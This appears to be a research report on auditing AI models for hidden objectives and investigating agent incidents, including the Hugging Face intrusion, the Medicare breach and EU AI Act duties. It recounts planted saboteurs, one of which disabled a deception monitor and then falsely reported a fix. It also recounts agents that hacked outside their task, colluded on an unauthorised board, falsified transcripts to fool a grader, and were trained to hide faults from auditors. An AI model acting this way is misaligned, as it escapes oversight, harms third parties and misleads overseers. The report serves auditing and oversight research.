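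Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The stronger is that they could support a statement such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself elsewhere", which they consider well out of reach. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is lying about such a goal, and a detector then classifies the model's answer as honest. If the detector is right 65% of the time on both lies and honest answers, as the "did you lie?" probe's score on trained models would suggest, the probability of a lie falls only to 35%. At 52% accuracy, it falls to 48%.

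The weaker hope is that a detector can contribute to a wider audit even if it responds to something merely associated with lying. Auditors can use a suspicious score to decide where to look, then confirm the problem by other means. Cooney and colleagues think this is still plausible and want it tested in contests where one team trains models to evade the detectors and another tries to catch those models.

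## What audits of models with planted faults show

If an auditor searches a commercial model for a hidden objective and finds nothing, the auditor learns little about how well the search worked, because nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. They call the experiment an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study.

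### How an auditing game works

1. Researchers choose a fault, such as a secret preference for one country's interests, and train a model to have it.
2. They check that the model shows the fault, and often train it further not to admit the fault when asked.
3. Auditors investigate with a fixed set of tools and a limit on time or effort.
4. Someone compares the auditors' conclusion with the truth.

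Because the researchers planted the faults, they can calculate the auditors' detection rate. But if every model in the game has a fault, they can't measure how often auditors would report a fault in a clean model. The auditors may also know that there is something to find, whereas someone checking claim 6, that the coding agent has no hidden objective, does not.

### Games with human auditors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports the best-known auditing game, which Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even where those programs grade badly. If a reward model wrongly favoured long lists, for example, a language model with this objective would write long lists whether or not they helped. The researchers also trained the model to hide this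 objective.

The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the planted fault, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the fault, and searches of the training data for suspicious documents. This is some evidence for giving auditors deeper access, but four teams are too few to show which part of the access mattered. One of the methods, searching the training data, requires no understanding of the model's internals.

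People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers later replaced the teams with AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs, and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. (Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the ten.)

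A more recent game included benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to classify the five models. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

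In one conversation, the user asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI models for deception. The saboteur edited the program's detection functions so that they returned nothing, then reported that it had fixed the service.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A company that read only the summary would probably have cleared the other two.

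These saboteurs were also easy to catch. Nobody had trained them to hide from auditors, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues leave three cases to future work: subtler sabotage, models trained to conceal their sabotage, and models that recognize when they are being tested.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of models to compare auditing tools. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which made 56 models. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

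The four ways pair two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training the model not to admit it. The researchers taught the behaviour with either example conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker version of this training used only examples of what to say, which were answers rewritten so that they didn't reveal the behaviour. The stronger version also used the original admissions as examples of what not to say.

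An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

Several of the tools were black-box, meaning they needed no access to the model's internals. Three of these changed how the agent could prompt the model. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. All three require more control over the input than a chat window gives.

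With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding prefilling, text completion or user sampling made almost no difference unless the researchers also added scaffolding, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool and the agent received all the results. With scaffolding, the success rate was 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling, the three highest scores in the study. Another black-box tool, Petri, which gave the agent records of automated test conversations, lowered success to 30.9%.

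The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they favour. Their value depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour taught with | Concealment training | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone | Black-box results |
|---|---|---|---|
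| Documents | Good examples | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% with scaffolded text completion |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | Fell by 3.5 points | 82.6% with scaffolded text completion |
| Conversations | Good examples | Stayed at about 34% | Modest gains |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | Fell by 3.8 points | No tool gained more than 2.1 points |

The 86.6% figure deserves some suspicion because these models had been trained on tens of thousands of documents describing their planted faults. A tool that makes a model continue a document is well suited to drawing out those descriptions. A model whose fault arose by accident would probably not have been trained on such documents.

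White-box tools can lower an auditing agent's success rate by distracting it. Steering a model towards honesty cut the agent's success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models often generated false confessions of faults, and the agent followed these false leads.

In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent find a problem it usually missed, as defenders of the method had hoped. One group of models produced answers sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features included AI governance and criticism of government. However, activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and two scaffolded black-box tools in 15.

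In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the autoencoder. The model faked programming solutions, and one of the features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found several such gaps between the evidence a tool produces and how an agent uses it, and they expect that more capable agents may narrow them. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when they ran the study, so the success rates probably understate what a current agent could do.

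The advantage of black-box tools may also be limited to these faults, most of which show up in conversation if someone asks the right question. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### When the model explains itself falsely

If a model will describe its own fault, an auditor doesn't need to read its activations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore controlled what models said about themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten listed facts. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might be to violate it when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

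A third of the models learned to explain the real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule about unrelated facts. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict 90 more. These are some of its average scores:

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
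|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. It and a simpler method of the same type were the only white-box tools that reliably helped. The model's own explanation helped more than either tool when it was true, but was slightly worse than no explanation when it was false. An auditor can't tell in advance which of the three columns a real model belongs in, so relevance patching is valuable mainly because it worked about equally well in all of them.

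Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other tools failed. Logit lens readings, for example, depended mostly on which fact they were about, and hardly at all on whether the model's rule used that fact. They showed that the model had registered the logging setting, but not whether the setting affected the decision. By contrast, more than half of the variation in relevance patching scores was explained by whether the rule used the fact.

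Even the best gains were small. When a rule depended on four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the audit and gained one or two percentage points over relevance patching.

### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers can also study behaviour that nobody planted, as long as they can check explanations of it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for surprising responses to real users' prompts and proposes causes. It tests each cause with a counterfactual experiment, which changes part of the prompt and runs the model again.

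In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that generates random numbers. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses was wrong.

The researchers then asked whether white-box tools help an AI agent predict the results of such experiments. The agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, or with agents from any of the three companies tested. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, and that didn't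 help either.

The tools usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The sentence-writing tool stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similarly, most tools in *Pando* showed what information a model had encoded but not which information it used.

The study excluded steering and activation patching, because an agent that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Its results are therefore not evidence against those methods. The study also covers only behaviour whose cause can be removed from the prompt, and a hidden objective might have no such cause.

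The experiments are more useful than the tools for checking claim 5, that the coding agent's stated reasons caused its actions. Suppose the agent says it deleted a file because an instruction told it to tidy the folder. An auditor can remove the instruction, run the task 30 times, and see whether the deletions stop. If they continue at the same rate, the stated reason was not necessary for the deletion. If they stop, the instruction mattered, although other unstated causes may have mattered too. Anyone who can run the same model on the same task can repeat this check. A full automated investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues roughly one to two dollars.

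### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders helped in some auditing games but not with natural behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody had planted. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a fault with narrow training leaves something unusual inside the model. For example, if researchers train a model to conceal a word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active inside the model but appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, which doesn't stand out.

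This may also explain some impressive results. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for features that a model has but a panel of other models lacks. Their method ranked the planted feature first in all six runs, but the planted objectives included promoting an invented dessert brand, which no other model would be expected to represent.

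In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method of planting a fault matters. They used seven training methods to give small open models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

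The tools' success still varied widely. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time in models trained by the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original training. The average fell to 16.3% for new models trained on the outputs of models that already had a quirk, and to 5.6% where the earlier models had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. No ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, tools and base models. The tools did best when they could compare the model with a version from before the quirk, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have.

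These results suggest that the usual planted faults are too easy to find. But planting can also make a fault harder to find, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that a sample of the *Pando* models scored about 14% lower than their base model on chat quality, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. They retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to become more useful where general ability recovered most.

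That finding weakens one argument for testing tools on planted faults. Zhong and colleagues argue that their models are a favourable case, so a tool that fails on them is unlikely to work on real faults. This holds only if planting makes faults easier to find, and it may sometimes make them harder to find with the logit lens.

A better defence of planted faults is that they have no substitute. Auditors most need white-box tools for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that researchers need to try these tools on broadly similar questions with known answers, and that failure there is a bad sign for the harder cases. Planted faults are also the only practical way to test human auditors. If an audit team misses a model that sabotages overtly, its clean results for other models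 mean little, however artificial the test was. Szablewski and colleagues also accept planted faults, but want each tool tested on many kinds, using models that show the fault at similar rates.

### What detection rate an auditor could state

A regulator might ask how often an audit would find a hidden objective if there were one. The Anthropic game with clean models comes closest to an answer because it measured both missed saboteurs and false alarms. At 95% confidence, finding all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and raising no false alarm on two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

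*AuditBench* is larger, but every model in it has a fault and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it gives no false-alarm rate at all. Suppose, generously, that an auditor could achieve the same detection rates without any false alarms, and began with a 10% suspicion that a model had a hidden fault. A clean audit would then reduce the suspicion as follows:

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Suspicion after a clean audit |
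|---|---|---|
| 22% | Average of all tools, hardest class of models | 8.0% |
| 58% | Best tool, all models | 4.5% |
| 87% | Best tool, easiest class of models | 1.5% |

The auditor doesn't know which row applies, because nobody knows which kind of planted fault a natural fault would resemble. These rates could also be lower for a model that can recognise an audit and mislead the auditor.

An auditor could honestly give a regulator a narrower figure: the detection rate for a stated list of planted faults, in a stated model, with stated tools. To support a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to find 29 out of 29 different faults. Showing a false-alarm rate of at most 10% with the same confidence would also require correctly clearing 29 out of 29 clean models. *AuditBench* has only 14 different behaviours, so even a perfect score on it would show only that the detection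 rate is at least about 81%, again with 95% confidence. The faults would also need to be planted in copies of the model under audit, as in Anthropic's game, and an outside auditor can do this only if the developer lets them fine-tune the model.

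## What investigations of agents in use have established

After a real incident, investigators have to work out what the agents did and why, whereas the researchers in an auditing game already know the fault. Investigators depend on the surviving records, which the developer usually holds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

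The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They worked from three main sources:

- About 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. These came to over 70,000 messages and files.
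- About 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its full chain of thought, often millions of tokens long.
- Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

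OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The first figure is more reliable because it comes from a simple text search for the board's address, which found 1,196 transcripts and which anyone with the files could repeat. The second comes from transcripts that GPT-5.6 Sol classified for the investigators, and it depends on what counts as joining, which could include only doing preparatory work for the attack.

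### How complete the record was

OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators had to find out how much was missing. They took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. With about 285 transcripts, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

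OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, and METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to the agent responsible. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. With 99 of 100 messages traced, the lower 95% confidence limit is about 95%, so "well over 95%" is a best estimate and the true share could be slightly lower.

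This check comes close to the strict standard for verification, because its error can be measured and a second party repeated it. It also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts until the third visit, when they had the larger set.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsifications in which the recorded output did not come from the recorded command. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling the program that would score their work, and hardly ever about fooling people. METR found no intermediate cases, which it would expect more ambitious tampering to have left behind, but it cannot rule out that it missed some.

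Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agents' activity, partly because the agents' working environments sometimes reset and erased recent history. Claim 2, that a log records every action, would have been false for these agents, even though OpenAI kept unusually detailed records. To verify claim 2, an auditor has to compare the log with a separate record, as METR did, and check that the agent cannot write to either.

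### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR reached a different view after reading the agents' chains of thought. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the answer that marked a task as solved, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of them joined the attack hoping to learn how that program worked.

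The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never set up. Investigators probably could not have learned this from a list of the agents' actions alone, because an agent searching private files for answers does much the same things as one searching for details of the scoring.

The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about actions. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

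| Reason found in the transcript | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling model had to pick one main reason, it chose the scoring program for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Other labels changed a lot with the criterion. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict reading, and about 50% did under looser ones.

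The labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a problem because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The model also made plain mistakes, such as inventing differences between two datasets. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days, and METR could not rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

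Even perfect labels would describe only what the agents wrote. A counterfactual experiment could test whether a written reason mattered, for example by rerunning an agent after telling it that nobody would read its transcript. That requires access to the model, which OpenAI had made unavailable. METR's account of motive is therefore a well-supported interpretation, but it does not verify anything like claim 5, that an agent's stated reasons are the ones that caused its actions.

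There is firmer evidence that the agents' reasoning identified the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample METR examined for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

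### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions. These did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction.

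One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral party to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism is fair, since the restrictions mean that nobody outside OpenAI has independently answered the excluded questions. But they give little reason to doubt the count of 1,200 agents, which METR could check against two sets of records.

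OpenAI also reconstructed the events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which says the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. Since OpenAI supplied METR's data, agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sets of records. Hugging Face provides some separate corroboration, as it reported cutting off access on 13 July, when the transcripts show the agents losing access.

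### Means, motive and opportunity inside four companies

A few months before the attack, METR had asked more broadly whether agents that AI companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In May, METR published its answer for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

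Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought. Each also provided confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR combined this with its own tests and public documents, and divided the evidence in three:

- Means: what harmful actions the agents could take.
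- Motive: whether they might attempt them.
- Opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

An agent's motive is a matter of its tendencies, which are harder to test than its capabilities. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies. These incidents make it credible that agents would break rules while pursuing a task, but further evidence is needed to show that they would try to keep running without permission.

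The July attack fits METR's assessment fairly well. Hundreds of agents carried out an unauthorised operation over several days. But OpenAI had launched them all, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July.

The companies had less control over publication than in the Hugging Face investigation. They saw a draft a week in advance but had no right to approve the report. They could decide which of their confidential information it included, and could have details removed or made anonymous. METR noted removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

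Any company could also have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and readers would never have known that it had taken part. A company with bad results would have had the most reason to withdraw. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public may see. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development, but outsiders cannot repeat the assessment because the evidence is confidential. The conclusion is an informed expert judgement, and METR gives no error rate for it.

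### Twelve weeks of delay in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the blocks on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

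Documents later tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
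- On 11 September, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the website had a vulnerability.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

OpenAI therefore took up to eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. The government had not found it independently. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it.

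A delay like this makes some claims harder to check. OpenAI, which was responsible for the agent, said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI did offer supporting evidence. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability in September, which showed that someone could have got in. To establish what the agent did in June, it would need the website's logs from that day or the agent's full transcript. Meanwhile, staff had begun to secure the website, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform. Both steps were sensible, but they changed the system that an investigator would want to test.

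Ministers described the impact as minor, and no public evidence contradicts them. But the longer the delay, the more a statement like this depends on records that someone happened to keep.

### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the coding agent deletes a customer database in March and an investigator arrives in June. The investigator needs six things to reconstruct the agent's decision. The Hugging Face case shows how several of them can be missing or misleading.

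- **Model version.** The investigator needs the exact weights that were running. OpenAI had kept the main model but made it unavailable even to its own researchers.
- **Prompts.** These include the developer's standing instructions and anything else the agent may have treated as an instruction. At OpenAI, agents received assignments from other agents through the message board.
- **Memory.** This includes the agent's notes and summaries from earlier work. After a reset, one agent came across messages of its own and wrote that it did not remember sending them.
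- **Tool outputs.** The agent acted on what its tools returned at the time, whether or not it was accurate.
- **Permissions.** An investigator has to know what the agent could reach at that moment. By 13 July, agents had gained administrator rights over an internal OpenAI system that nobody had meant to give them.
- **Random settings.** The software that runs a model usually picks each token with the help of random numbers. The settings include how much randomness it allows and the seed, the number from which it generates the rest.

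Investigators also need to know the order of events. The OpenAI transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from tool outputs that happened to show the agent the time. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so that METR could test this method. Laws that require operators to keep logs will help investigators reconstruct events only if the logs record all of this information and the agent cannot alter them without being detected.

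### Why a later rerun can differ

If everything except the seed was preserved, the investigator can put the coding agent back in the same position and watch what it does. But if the agent had a 5% chance of deleting the database at that point, 20 reruns would show no deletion about 36% of the time. It takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few reruns without a deletion therefore don't show that the log is wrong or that the fault has gone away. The investigator can use reruns to estimate how likely the decision was, but the log remains the main evidence of what happened.

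Because the investigators still had the model and the agent's summary of its work, AISI could use a replay to show that the Mythos 5 attack was not a fluke.

Often the model itself has changed. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) considers an examiner who asks why a bank's agent rejected a loan six months earlier. By then the supplier may have updated the model or its instructions, even if the bank changed nothing. In an experiment on credit data, Han found that a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the decision threshold.

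Suppose a bank approves applications that score 0.500 or above. In January, its model scored an application 0.496, and the bank refused it. In July, the updated model scores the same application 0.505, and the bank approves it. A bank examiner using the updated model cannot reproduce the refusal, and any reasons the model gives will be reasons for an approval.

Han calls this kind of shortfall the "Verifiability Gap" and defines it for a single decision:

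gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The amount of evidence required rises with the agent's authority. An agent that only summarises a loan application needs less evidence than one that can refuse the loan. The amount available depends on whether anyone can explain the decision faithfully and reconstruct how the agent reached it. Han's gap concerns a single past decision and the evidence that remains of it, whereas the verification gap is between rules and available checks. A particular refusal can therefore be impossible to substantiate even if the system is well tested and fair.

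Han argues that it is not enough for the bank to insist on a fixed model version, because fixing the version of a model that a supplier hosts does not preserve everything around it. Recording each verdict is not enough either, because a different process can produce the same verdict. Han also reports that a system can be perfectly reproducible after it has lost the ability to tell one credit application from another. For example, a model that refused everyone would reproduce every past refusal.

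Han's experiments are about finance, and the credit score example shows that an update can reverse a decision, but not how often this happens. The problem is probably worse for agents that browse the web or edit shared code, because their operators control less of what they respond to.

### Rates, and incidents that nobody noticed

Claim 4 is about how often serious harm occurs, so using incidents as evidence for it requires knowing how many comparable tasks ended without harm.

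About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part in the Hugging Face attack. They did not act independently, so for estimating how often agents attack, the case is closer to one event than to 700. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. If the first few agents had never found a way to communicate, there might have been no attack. The conditions were also unusual, because the tasks called for hacking, many were impossible, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol.

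In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. But one breach in billions would be a meaningful rate only if the review reliably found nearly all breaches, and most of those runs probably never involved a government website.

Nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. Hugging Face cut the agents off while OpenAI was unaware of the attack. In Australia, OpenAI found a breach that the government had missed. In both cases, one of the two parties best placed to notice did not, so there may well be other cases that neither noticed. With two independent records of the same activity, investigators can estimate what each one misses, as METR did when it tested its transcripts against the message board. Outsiders seldom have even one such record for agents in ordinary use.

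## What European Union law asks and what can be checked

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand answers from AI companies about incidents like these. That power comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act covers high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses, and the general-purpose models that most agents run on. It uses "provider" for a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system in its own work.

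### When the duties apply

| From | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which lawyers usually call the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

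The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them, although it calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". The high-risk rules would apply to an agent that decides on loan applications, because assessing creditworthiness is a listed use. They usually would not apply to the coding agent, because editing code is not on the list.

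### What each article requires

| Article | Property required | Evidence the Act accepts | What current methods can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log relevant events automatically | Technical documentation | Whether the log is complete, given a separate record |
| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Instructions for use | What an output means, but not reliably why the model produced it |
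| 14 | People can oversee the system, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it | Documented design and oversight measures | Whether stopping works, and how well people interpret cases with known answers |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declared metrics and test results | Accuracy on stated tasks, and resistance to the attacks tried |
| 55 | The provider has evaluated the model and reduced systemic risks | State-of-the-art evaluations, or adherence to a code of practice | Whether the evaluations took place, but only partly whether the risk is low |
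| 86 | A person affected by a decision gets a clear explanation of it | The deployer's explanation | Whether the stated factors mattered, if the same model is still available |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | The Commission's own findings | Capabilities and visible behaviour, but not the absence of a hidden objective |

For most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit, the provider assesses its own system and does not have to involve an outside body. Authorities can ask for the documentation later. Under the Act, a provider's statement is therefore often enough, even though verification would require an independent check.

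**Article 12** requires a system to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor how it works. This is narrower than claim 2, that a log records every action. An auditor can test this ability by having the loan agent perform known actions and comparing its log with a separate record. But except for remote biometric identification, the article doesn't list what each entry must contain, so a log could comply and still omit the agent's memory or the exact model version. Providers and deployers must generally keep logs for at least six months, and an investigation may start later than that.

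**Article 13** requires enough transparency for a deployer to interpret the system's output. Suppose the loan agent scores an application 0.496. If interpreting the score means knowing that the threshold is 0.500 and how often people with similar scores fail to repay, the bank can check this against its records. If it means knowing why the model gave that score, the bank faces the same problem as in checking claim 5 (that an agent's stated reasons are the ones that led to its decision). The article doesn't specify which meaning applies, but it requires information that helps to explain the output only "where applicable", which suggests that the first is often enough.

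On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission justifies the law partly by saying that it is "often not possible to find out why" an AI system took a particular action. The Act responds to this problem but does not provide a research method that would solve it.

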